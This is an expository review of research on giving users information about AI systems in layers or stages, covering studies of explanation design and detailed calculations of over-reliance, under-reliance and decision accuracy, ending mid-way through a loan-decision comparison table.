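# Staged disclosure of AI risk information, and whether it improves users' judgement

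## What staged disclosure is, and how its effect on judgement is measured

Staged disclosure is any design that gives people information about an AI system in parts over time instead of all at once. The parts may be an error rate, a list of questions the system handles badly, the reasons behind one answer, or a warning. Staged disclosure is usually defended as more comfortable for users, who don't want to read four pages of test results before asking about a rash. Asking users how they liked the screen does not show whether it also improves their judgement, so that they follow the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

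### From hidden menus to hidden warnings

Staged disclosure comes from office software. Xerox introduced the Star, a workstation with windows, icons and a mouse, in 1981. In *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of its designers describe a principle they called progressive disclosure, in which the system hides detail until users "ask or need to see it". Their main example is the property sheet, a form listing the settings of an object such as a paragraph. The box for entering a custom line height appeared only after the user picked "Other". The designers admit that hiding settings this way relies on guesses about which ones people will rarely change.

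A few years later, Carroll and Carrithers, in *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, took a commercial word processor and disabled the functions that beginners do not need but often use by mistake. This made learning more efficient in two experiments. In a companion study, learners on the full system spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version made impossible.

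In a December 2006 column, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen defined progressive disclosure as a pattern that "defers advanced or rarely used features to a secondary screen". Brajeshwar's *Progressive Disclosure by Jakob Nielsen (Usability Expert)* reproduces long passages of the column, including its two conditions for success. The designer must put everything that people often need on the first screen, and the way to the second screen must be obvious. Nielsen uses "staged disclosure" only for wizards, which take users through a fixed sequence of steps. This report uses the term more broadly, to cover wizards and other designs.

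The evidence that the pattern works for AI warnings is weaker than its age suggests. Nielsen's July 2026 article *Progressive Disclosure* presents the training-wheels work as the classic proof. But the training version switched functions off, and a learner who chose one got a message that it was not available. This supports removing things from a beginner's screen, but doesn't show whether people open a second layer when they need it. Nielsen also appeals to Hick's law, by which the time to choose among n equally likely options grows with log2(n + 1). Cutting 30 options to 3 reduces the decision from about 5 bits to 2. But the law hardly applies to someone reading an error rate, because they are not choosing from a menu.

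A 2018 proposal applied the pattern to explanations of AI output, which changed the kind of material behind the button. A writer who needs footnotes and can't find the command knows to look for it, but a patient about to follow wrong medical advice has no particular reason to press the button that shows the error rate, because the wrong answer looks like all the others. Nielsen's rule of splitting material by frequency of use therefore works badly for warnings, since a warning may matter only once a year but matter a great deal then. According to Brajeshwar's extracts from the 2006 column, Nielsen also counts it as a benefit that users assume whatever is on the first screen is important. By the same logic, they will assume an error rate on the second screen is a detail.

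In a 2026 article, Nielsen lists hiding a warning behind a sliding panel as a misuse of staged disclosure, and says that price, requirements, risks and privacy terms should stay on the first level. He also advises makers of AI products to give the answer first and put error bars and confidence caveats one tap deeper. These recommendations conflict when the uncertainty is itself the risk, as with an uncertain medical answer.

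### Three forms, and the single-shot label

Suppose a medical app examines a photo of a mole and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a doctor should look at it. Its makers know that it is right in 80 cases out of 100 and that it is less accurate on blurred photos and on dark skin.

The simplest way to pass this on is a single-shot label, which is one number, grade or icon shown once, with no further layer. For example, an app might show "80% accurate" next to every answer, with nothing to tap for more detail. That figure describes the whole app, whereas a confidence score describes one output, such as "62% likely to be correct" for a particular photo. A confidence score is also single-shot if it has no further layer.

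Under progressive disclosure, the app first shows a short layer, such as "Wrong in about 1 case in 5. See when." A tap opens the error rates for blurred photos and for different skin tones, and another tap opens the test results. The user decides how many of these further layers to open, if any.

In a sequential reveal, the system sets the order and timing. The app first marks the features of the mole it has picked out, then shows its known weaknesses, and gives its answer only after ten seconds. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design to tell people about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. Participants went through a series of cards, each covering one risk or mechanism. After five seconds, each card displayed questions about how important the information was and whether the participant had already known it.

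An adaptive cue appears only when the system estimates that the user trusts it too much or too little. For example, an app might warn that a photo is blurred if the user has accepted its last twelve answers within two seconds each, or give its reasons if the user keeps overruling it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations supporting the AI's advice appeared when users' trust was low. The aim was for users to reject good advice less often without accepting bad advice correspondingly more often.

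The Star designers' phrase "ask or need" covers two different triggers for disclosure. Progressive disclosure shows more when the user asks for it. The sequential reveal depends on the designer's judgement of what the user needs, and the adaptive cue depends on the system's running estimate of it, either of which can be wrong.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers have measured the effect of such designs in different ways that do not share a common scale. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) sorts user studies of AI explanations by what they measure: how well people do the task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it.

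Four terms keep these apart:

- Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong. The app calls a melanoma harmless and the user stays at home.
- Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is correct. The app recommends a doctor, rightly, and the user does not go.
- Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is.

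In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found several competing definitions for most of these words, some about beliefs and some about behaviour. Their own definition is based on belief, so trust is appropriate when a person judges the system to be exactly as trustworthy as it is.

A match of that kind does not ensure good decisions. Suppose a user follows 80 of the mole app's 100 answers, which matches its accuracy, but picks the 80 at random. On average, this user follows 64 correct answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 good decisions, whereas accepting every answer would make 80. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) therefore add two properties to calibration. Resolution means that trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Specificity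 means that the user can tell the system's stronger functions from its weaker ones. Both matter more than an average match to someone deciding whether to trust the app's answer about a single blurred photo.

Users' stated trust in an AI is a poor measure of their judgement. In a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had 298 people judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The correlation between trust on a questionnaire and the rate of agreeing with the AI was r = .25, so differences in stated trust account for about 6% of the differences in agreement. One reason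 is that reliance depends on more than trust. Drawing on older research on automation, Liao and Sundar list workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other influences.

Among 500 participants, Zhou and colleagues found that the risk cards moderately lowered trust in chatbots for health information compared with a generic disclaimer (d = −0.45), but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. The experiment did not record whether participants followed or rejected advice. It also cannot separate the effect of staging from the effect of giving more information, because the cards contained far more content than the disclaimer.

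### A hundred cases

Reliance and accuracy can also diverge, as a small calculation shows. The mole app answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. One group of users sees its answers through interface A, and another sees them through interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 40% |
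| Under-reliance | 5% | 15% |
| Answers followed in all | 90 | 76 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 80 |

On a yes/no question, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so users of A decide 76 + 6 = 82 cases correctly and users of B decide 68 + 12 = 80. B therefore lowers accuracy, even though it cuts over-reliance from 70% to 40%. B also looks better calibrated, because its users follow 76 answers in total from an app that is right 80 times, while users of A follow 90.

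The general formula is

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o),

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance. With p at 0.8, each point of extra under-reliance costs four times as much as a point of over-reliance saves. B saves 30 points of over-reliance, worth 6 cases, and pays with 10 points of under-reliance, worth 8. Put the same two interfaces on a weaker app that is right only 60 times and the order flips: 69 correct decisions with A, 75 with B. The break-even lies at an AI accuracy of 75%. An experimenter who loads the test with AI errors can thus make a warning look better than it would be in daily use.

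Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it counts all errors equally. B's users follow six fewer wrong answers but reject eight more correct ones, so B does less harm overall if following a wrong answer is more than a third more harmful than rejecting a correct one. In medicine, the harm of each error depends on the answer. Ignoring correct advice to see a doctor can be as dangerous as believing a wrong answer that something is harmless.

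In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain is not evidence that people got better at spotting errors, and the paper warns against reading it that way. The overall figure alone would hide this, so studies need to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, alongside the AI's accuracy.

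### The answer before the advice

In all these counts, "following" the advice includes having already agreed with it. A user who thought the mole harmless before the app said so counts as having followed the app, although the advice changed nothing. In the student experiment, participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time, but much of that agreement was coincidence. When participants had first given their own answer and the AI then disagreed, they switched to its answer only 35% of the time.

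To measure the effect of AI advice, a study has to record the user's answer before the advice appears. If the user and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. When the AI is right, the user should switch, and the share of these cases in which they do is called relative AI reliance. When the user is right, they should keep their answer, and the share of these cases in which they do is called relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports both measures for explanations that include examples. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that list features, and relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These intervals are so wide that the size of either effect is very uncertain, but the directions are consistent with people following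 the AI more readily in general, including when it was wrong.

Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice changes the behaviour under study. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Earlier experiments had found less over-reliance with it, but Spillner and colleagues found significantly more. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found about the same over-reliance after a first answer as when people got the AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation. According to the paper, this was probably because the explanation argued that the participant's own choice was the worse one. A fair test of two interfaces therefore requires a first answer from both groups or from neither. If the product will not ask for one, a separate group that never sees the advice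 can supply a baseline for the group as a whole, but not for each person.

### Who opens the second layer

Progressive disclosure has a difficulty of its own. A second layer can help only the people who open it. If it does nothing for the rest, then

average effect = opening rate × effect on those who open,

where the opening rate is the share of users who open a further layer when the interface offers one. Say that a page on blurred photos raises the accuracy of its readers by 10 points, and 20% of users read it. The average gain is 2 points. A single sentence on the first screen that helps everyone by 3 points does more good. Depth makes this worse quickly: if 20% open the second layer and 20% of those go on to a third, the third layer reaches 4% of users.

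This dilution also makes the effect harder to study. Detecting a gain of 2 points instead of 10 takes roughly 25 times as many participants, so a null result from a modest study may mean only that few people opened the layer. Comparing openers with non-openers would bias the result, because people who open a page of error rates are probably more careful to begin with. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning who is offered the layer, comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not, and publishing the opening rate.

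*Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes a set of measures for AI-assisted home search, including one similar to the opening rate. This "explanation engagement rate" is how often users read, expand or interact with the explanations next to a recommendation. The paper treats low engagement together with high acceptance as the most reliable numerical sign of a trust calibration problem. That seems too strong, because accepting recommendations without looking at the explanations is sensible and does little harm when the system is very accurate. The pattern becomes alarming once the error rate is known to be high, which can't be determined from the two usage figures alone.

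### The case for staging and the case against

The argument for staging starts from people's limited attention. Liao and Sundar draw on psychological theories in which people examine information carefully if they have the motivation and ability, and otherwise rely on surface cues and rules of thumb. A long list of caveats encourages them to rely on those cues. The 2025 review describes an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. Another study in the review found no significant difference in task performance between people given little information and people given a lot. Shorter explanations may therefore make people faster and more satisfied without improving their decisions.

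The other half of the argument for staged disclosure is that a number alone often tells users too little. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants read comic strips whose characters saw an AI estimate of how likely a draft post was to reveal who they were. The estimate listed the categories of personal detail in the post but gave no reasons. Participants wanted to know why a workplace or a location was risky, and how several harmless details could become dangerous together. The paper concludes that estimates alone are not enough to get people to reduce the risk well. A second layer is a natural place to give the reasons. People also differ in how much detail helps them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI felt surer about when to rely on a chatbot after seeing the risk cards than after the plain disclaimer, while those who were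 less inclined towards analytical thinking felt less sure. A fixed amount of detail doesn't suit both groups, and layers let people choose how much to read, provided that they can tell how much they need.

One argument against staged disclosure is that the first layer anchors users' judgement. A user who reads "80% accurate" has already formed a view of the app, and later details have to overcome it. Liao and Sundar report from the automation literature that existing trust affects which information people pick out and how they interpret it. A sequential reveal ensures that the later parts appear on the screen, but users still see one part first, and the designer's choice of that part determines the anchor.

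Unopened warnings may do harm, although the formula above treats them as harmless. In the website research that Liao and Sundar summarise, features such as a large number of links or the option to customise a page can themselves prompt trust, whatever the quality of the content. A button marked "How we tested this" could therefore reassure users who never press it and make their judgement worse. Users who do open the layer may not benefit either. The 2025 review reports that explanations based on rules or examples often increased reliance on AI predictions even when the predictions were wrong. If the second layer argues for the answer instead of giving reasons to doubt it, a high opening rate could leave people worse off than a low one.

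## The mood meter: where the proposal for AI explanations came from

In *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed giving AI explanations in layers, based on experiments with the E-meter, a web page that estimates people's moods from their writing. Participants wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. As they typed, a gauge filled and turned green for positive text, or emptied and turned red for negative text.

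The score came from a linear regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text:

mood score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₀₀x₆₀₀,

where wᵢ is the weight of word i, xᵢ marks its appearance in the text and c is a constant. Springer and Whittaker trained the model on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 users of an earlier mood-tracking project, who had rated their own mood with each entry. They kept the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. On entries held back from training, the model explained a quarter of the variation in mood (R² = 0.25). Its average error was 0.95 points on a scale from −3 to 3, or about 16 points on the gauge's scale of 0 to 100.

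One version of the page showed only the gauge. The other also coloured the words in the model's vocabulary, green for positive weights and orange or red for negative ones. Because the model only adds these weights, the colours almost completely explain how it calculates a score. Few AI systems can be explained this fully. Moods also suited the research because writers know how they felt and can check the score themselves.

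### What people expected and what they chose

For the first study, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had each try both versions. Half started with the gauge and half with the coloured words. The researchers dropped 26 people because of their answers to open questions, leaving 74 in the analysis.

Before writing anything, participants watched animations of both versions running on dummy Latin text and guessed how accurate each would be for them. Their guesses averaged 4.57 for the word version and 4.24 for the gauge. The paper reports this difference as t(73) = 5.452 with p = .022. These figures are consistent only if 5.452 is an F value, which would make the evidence for a difference fairly modest.

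The advantage disappeared with use. When Springer and Whittaker asked which version people would choose another time, 37 picked the word version and 37 the gauge. Trust did not differ significantly between the two, nor did cognitive load on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (p = .95), although 13 participants complained that the colours distracted them. With 74 people, an even split is compatible with a true preference of up to about 61% for either version, so it doesn't prove indifference.

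People's reasons for choosing the gauge are more informative than the split itself. Both versions ran the same model on single words, but nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge, about nine people, said it took the context or the whole text into account. Others had noticed the word version making mistakes, which the gauge would also have made but not shown. One participant "couldn't get past" the page marking "isolated" as unimportant, because their most negative thought depended on that word.

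### Twelve students and a button

For the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students but analysed only ten of the interviews, because two had no sound recording. All 12 students could see the gauge while they wrote. Six also saw the colours as they typed, while the other six saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?"

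Several students expected the word "I" to be neutral and were puzzled that the page coloured it as slightly negative. Springer and Whittaker count the system as correct, because other research links frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. That research justifies the weight as an average over many writers. But the students had a point, because it is weak evidence of whether "I" was a sign of sadness in one student's text.

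Four students thought that the gauge and the colours contradicted each other. Some had assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of green words to red ones, but it also depends on the size of each word's weight. A text with five green words worth +0.1 each and one red word worth −0.8 looks mostly green, but the words lower its score by 0.3 overall. One student worked this out after noticing that "upset" moved the meter more than other words. Others would have preferred to see only the few words that mattered most.

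### The layered design

One student who had pressed the button pointed at it again and asked whether it would show more. It would not, and the student said "Damn it" and asked for bullet points on why the system worked the way it did. From this exchange, Springer and Whittaker got the idea that each further press could reveal another layer of explanation. They sketched this design for the E-meter and for a medical tool that predicts a patient's risk of disease.

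| | E-meter | Medical risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The gauge alone | A risk score with a short explanation in words |
| First request | One sentence saying that the score comes from word weights | Charts of the features that contribute most |
| Second request | A few words with large, high-confidence contributions | Similar patients and what happened to them |
| Third request | The other words that contributed | A tool for changing a patient's details and seeing how the risk moves |
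| Later requests | How the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model | |

In his doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) connects this design to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give listeners as much information as they need and no more. The medical tool keeps its interactive part until last because someone who has asked three times is probably willing to spend time on it.

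None of these layers gives an error rate. A user could open every layer of the E-meter without learning that its scores are off by 16 points on average. The layers explain how a score was produced, but users have to work out for themselves how far to rely on it.

The two studies motivated the design of the layered E-meter but did not test it, since nobody used it. The first study compared a score alone with the same score plus a constant explanation, neither of which is staged. The second had one button that revealed one layer, but pressing it was part of the procedure, so the study gives no useful measure of how often people would choose to open a layer. The paper also leaves out the students' survey answers, which served mainly to prompt discussion.

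Participants in both studies had no decision to make. They already knew their own mood, so there was no advice for them to follow or reject. Springer and Whittaker call progressive disclosure a promising approach for future work, and they expect it to make people accept intelligent systems more readily. To test judgement, researchers would need participants who don't already know the right answer. They could ask participants to guess strangers' moods from texts the strangers had written, with the E-meter's help. They could then use the strangers' own ratings to see when the E-meter was wrong and whether participants had followed it.

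### Errors behind the first layer

Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simplified feedback that "hides potential system errors", so that users can form a working idea of the system. But that idea may be wrong, as it was for the people who thought the gauge understood context, in which case a simple first layer can raise trust by misleading users.

A smaller experiment shows how much difference the hidden detail can make. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, gave 41 people either the gauge alone or the gauge with coloured words, and asked them to rate the E-meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The participants also rated how positive their text was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be. With V for the gap between those two ratings, the fitted regression comes to

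gauge alone: perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74V,

gauge with coloured words: perceived accuracy = 5.59 − 0.68V.

When the E-meter agreed with the writer, people rated the gauge alone about 7 out of 7 and the coloured words 5.6. The ratings were equal when the meter and the writer differed by about 1.3 points. At larger gaps, the colours made people more forgiving. At a gap of 3 points, the predicted ratings are 1.8 for the gauge and 3.5 for the words. These figures are rough, because the sample was small and two of the published standard errors don't match their p-values.

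Springer and Whittaker treat the lower ratings from satisfied users as a drawback of transparency, but those ratings could equally be a correction. A 7 out of 7 is too high for a model that explains a quarter of the variation in mood, and one accurate score is weak evidence that the next will be accurate. However, some participants may have been rating only the score on the screen, in which case a 7 was fair.

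In the dissertation, Springer quotes a participant who wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw "thrilled" treated as very positive. The model cannot handle "not". A writer who saw only the gauge, and whose score happened to be right, would have no hint of this flaw, which could make the score for the next text wrong.

The danger is greater where users can't check the answer. People who saw only the gauge judged its accuracy almost entirely by how closely its reading matched their own (the correlation between the gap and perceived accuracy was −0.90). A patient reading a risk score has no equally reliable point of comparison. A companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), cites evidence that people may find even random output moderately accurate.

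There is still a reasonable case for hiding some errors. Small mistakes about single words can cancel out in the total, so one odd colour can mislead a user into rejecting a good score. Leaving out the minor words could prevent this without deceiving anyone, as long as the first layer also showed how far off the scores usually are, in a line such as "On average 16 points away from the writer's own rating."

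### Springer's later answer

Springer argues in the dissertation that if users hold false beliefs about an algorithm, designers need to expose and counteract them. He also accepts that explanations meant to persuade users may have to hide information that would make them doubt the system, while users who want to audit the system need that information. His solution depends on the stakes. Persuasion may be acceptable in a system that recommends entertainment, where users can easily reverse a bad choice, but people making serious decisions need explanations they can audit. He suggests giving doctors explanations that encourage them to question a prediction.

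This distinction is sensible but hard to reconcile with the medical risk tool, which the dissertation keeps as an example of the layered design. A doctor could audit that tool by opening all its layers, but would need some reason to do so. Springer and Whittaker also kept the original recommendation in the 2020 journal version of their work, which covers four studies. Its abstract again suggests that users may benefit from feedback that is simple at first and hides potential errors.

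Springer's later studies suggest that people who already disagree with the system look longest at its explanations. In one, 53 people each wrote two texts, and the E-meter interrupted each text three times to show the coloured words. Participants looked about 7% longer for every point of disagreement with the gauge, and about 23% longer at maximum disagreement. They looked longest the first time. By the end, 52 of the 53 understood that the E-meter scored individual words, which is good evidence that the detail can teach people how a simple model works.

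The other study took place at a university that was about to introduce a tool to predict which students would not return the following autumn. The tool rated each student's risk as low, moderate or high, and a "View Detail" link opened a page listing the factors behind the rating. Springer interviewed 17 student advisors as they tried it on students they knew. Advisors who disagreed with a rating were eager to see the explanation, while those who agreed often looked at it only after the interviewer nudged them.

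That pattern is bad for catching over-reliance. *What Are You Hiding?* proposes a system that explains itself only when it detects that its output has surprised the user. This system would also miss over-reliance, because a user who agrees with a mistake isn't surprised.

Among the advisors who did look, the explanation could move opinion either way. One had expected a high-risk rating for a student whom the tool rated as low-risk. The detail page listed the student's international status, which the advisor had overlooked, and the advisor then accepted the low rating. Another agreed with a moderate rating until the page gave a first-term grade average of 3.3, which the advisor thought might really be 1.8. Springer presents the first case as reassurance and the second as an explanation undermining a prediction. But if the grade was wrong, the second advisor had found a real error in the data,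 which a detail page ought to make possible. The study can't show which advisor judged better, because the ratings were predictions and the interviews did not follow up on what happened to the students.

The advisors also wanted more layers. They asked what some of the factors meant and how many failing grades it took to count against a student. One found the explanation interesting but said it "doesn't lead me to do anything about support". A further layer suggesting what kind of help a student needs might be useful to advisors, but the 2018 design doesn't include one.

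### Layers for a text generator and a diagnosis tool

Muralidhar (2025) later applied the idea to generative AI in a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*. Muralidhar designed layered prototypes for two commercial products: Notion.ai, which writes text from a prompt, and Docus.ai, which offers users possible diagnoses.

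The Notion.ai prototype highlighted keywords in the prompt and showed a word cloud to help users see how the system had interpreted it. One test prompt described Atlanta as a beautiful place to fall in love with, and the word cloud showed that the system had misunderstood "love". Muralidhar also asked users whether they would rather see the highlighting or the word cloud first. For Docus.ai, she put follow-up questions and diagnostic questions on separate screens, and used causal diagrams to answer users' "why" and "how" questions.

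The Notion.ai study had 30 participants and the Docus.ai study had 50. For the latter, Muralidhar also interviewed eight doctors and eight medical students. She concludes from their feedback that progressive disclosure works for building a transparent interface, that the order of explanations matters, and that explanations should come gradually and in small pieces. She also warns that too much detail could help users game a text generator, and that giving potential patients specific information about their ailments carries risks.

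Interviews and questionnaires are good for finding such problems. A doctor can point out that a screen might frighten a patient, and users can say which of two panels they want first. Interviews also revealed the students' confusion over "I", which accuracy scores probably would not have shown. Such feedback can show that people understand a screen, or at least think they do, and would be willing to use it.

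It is much weaker evidence that they will judge the AI's answers better. The E-meter participants changed their minds about which version was better after using both, and some preferred the gauge for an ability it did not have. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a factorial test from 2026, also found that users preferred summaries but did not evaluate the AI any better with them. To test judgement in Docus.ai, researchers would need to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, with and without the layers.

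## Explanations opened on request: training-data facts and chat

Most AI systems learn from a collection of examples, the training data, and inherit its gaps. A hiring tool that learned mostly from the records of young men may misjudge older women, and its rating of an applicant doesn't show the reason. Developers can look for such gaps in a datasheet, which records how a dataset was created, whom it covers and which uses it suits. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the datasheet for ordinary users as a short page that shows more detail on request.

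The first layer briefly described five topics: how the developers collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential issues, and general information. A user who opened a topic saw questions with their answers. People in pilot tests said this kept the text manageable, because they could go straight to what interested them. Anik and Bunt then interviewed 17 people about an early version. Fourteen thought it covered enough, but three found the answers too shallow, and the researchers added detail to almost all the answers. Sixteen of the 17 thought such explanations could affect their trust in a system. This doesn't show whether they would trust the right systems.

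### Four versions of one explanation

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, later tested progressive disclosure itself with 32 participants. They wrote a summary and a detailed explanation of the same training data, each with and without progressive disclosure, for a total of four versions. The AI system recommended real estate. Participants read about its training data, wrote down what they saw as its advantages and disadvantages, and rated its trustworthiness and fairness. They also rated how well they understood it, how much they had learned and how much mental effort the task took, and then took part in interviews.

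The detailed explanations raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they also raised cognitive load. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that load, but it did improve participants' sense of having learned something. Anik and Bunt's companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), reports that the load from the detailed explanations was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and that progressive disclosure made no meaningful difference to trust or perceived understanding. The preference for summaries mentioned at the end of the last section comes from Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* Anik also writes there that the detailed progressive version was the best of the four and that its load was comparable to that of the summaries.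 The published paper deserves more weight where it conflicts with the project page.

A sample of 32 can detect only large effects. Anik's page describes random assignment to one of the four versions, which would leave 16 people with progressive disclosure and 16 without. With groups of that size, a difference has to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. If the load ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, progressive disclosure would have had to lower an average of 3.5 to about 2.3. The study would miss a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation almost three times out of four. Showing that progressive disclosure helps more with long texts than with short ones would be even harder, because with eight people per version, one benefit would have to exceed the other by about two standard deviations.

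The study may have been more sensitive than this. Participants may have used more than one version, since they would need to see both detailed explanations and summaries to prefer one over the other. If everyone had used both static and progressive pages, 32 people would be enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Even so, the result on load is weak evidence that progressive disclosure doesn't save effort. The extra load from detail was statistically significant, but small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

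None of the ratings shows whether people's judgement of the tool improved. Anik and Bunt tried to measure real understanding by checking the accuracy of participants' written critiques, but found this hard to do reliably because participants drew different but equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. They worry that the detailed explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. Participants read some parts of the detailed text and skipped others, possibly choosing the parts that fitted their first impression.

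The summaries, however, sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful. Anik and Bunt see this as a risk because people with too little information can't reason critically about a system. But someone who has read only four lines about a system's training data ought to be doubtful. Lower trust after a summary is a fault only if the system deserves more trust, and the ratings don't show whether it does. Participants also had no consequential decision to make, so they had no correct or wrong advice to follow.

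### Faults nobody asks about

An earlier experiment shows a problem with making people ask for information. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) gave 39 people information about the data behind an automated hiring system. One group read it as a "data story", a continuous account in a fixed order. The other group used a question-and-answer page that showed each piece only on request. Both formats contained the same facts, at a similar length and reading level. Participants wrote critiques of the system, which two people independently coded for accuracy, range of issues and depth of reasoning.

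According to Anik's project page for *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, readers of the story connected several issues and reasoned about the system as a whole. People with the question page wrote more precise critiques and felt more in control, but they investigated only what they already suspected and missed problems they did not know to ask about. According to the published abstract, which is more cautious, the format can affect the emphasis and accuracy of critiques and how useful the explanation seems. Because Anik's page and the paper differ so much on the 2026 study, "only what they already suspected" is probably too strong, but a tendency in that direction is easy to believe.

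Nine of the 17 participants in the 2021 interviews did not know that machine learning systems can be unfair, which suggests the problem could be common. One of them reasoned that a computer program "should be fair" because computers are accurate. People who believe this would learn the most from a topic called "Potential issues", but they have little reason to open it.

Even when a fair share of users open an explanation, most of them can be people who already suspected the problem. Suppose a hiring tool rates older applicants unreliably, and a page behind a button explains the fault. Of 100 managers who use the tool, 30 already suspect something of the kind and 70 do not. If 80% of the suspicious managers and 10% of the others open the page, 31 managers read it. But 24 of those 31 already suspected a fault, and 63 of the 70 unsuspecting managers remain unaware of it. The page would do more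 good if a random 31 of the 100 read it, because about 22 of them would learn something new.

A continuous text avoids the problem only for people who read all of it. Finding a particular fact in it also takes longer, which is a drawback for a manager with a specific worry. Anik suggests combining the two formats, with a short narrative that everyone reads first and further detail on demand.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chat

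A chat interface might help people who don't know what to ask, since it can suggest questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared chat with a dashboard in an experiment with 306 people. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops methods for explaining what a model has done. Each participant judged ten loan applications, using eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI model's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. In a pilot test, 20 people without the model got about 60% right.

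One group saw only the verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with five tabs, each holding one kind of explanation:

- how one fact, such as income, affects creditworthiness in general
- which facts mattered most for this verdict
- the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict
- what the model would decide about an altered application
- the sequence of steps that led to the verdict

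Another group got the same five explanations by pressing buttons in a scripted chatbot. A variant of this chatbot steered the conversation towards the three facts the participant had given as reasons for their first answer, so that they could compare their reasoning with the model's. He and colleagues later added a group whose chatbot ran on GPT-4, a large language model, and accepted any typed question, with the five standard questions offered as suggestions. Because this group was added later and was not in the preregistered plan, comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons among the original four groups.

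He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between people who used the dashboard and people who used the scripted chat, so their tests don't support the abstract's claim that the chat improved both more than the dashboard did. Both groups rated the model as more understandable and predictable than people who saw the verdict alone did, but the groups' ratings of its reliability and their overall trust in it did not differ significantly from those of the verdict-only group.

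The effects on reliance were much clearer. The paper gives each group's accuracy and how often its members ended up agreeing with the model, and these two averages are enough to work out over-reliance and under-reliance. If A is accuracy and G is agreement, the average number of wrong verdicts followed, out of three, is

(10G − 10A + 3) / 2.

For the scripted chat, this gives (8.9 − 6.7 + 3) / 2 = 2.6 out of 3, or 87%. The table gives the results for all five groups, with over-reliance and under-reliance calculated this way.

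| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Under-reliance | 24% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Kept a correct first answer against a wrong verdict | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

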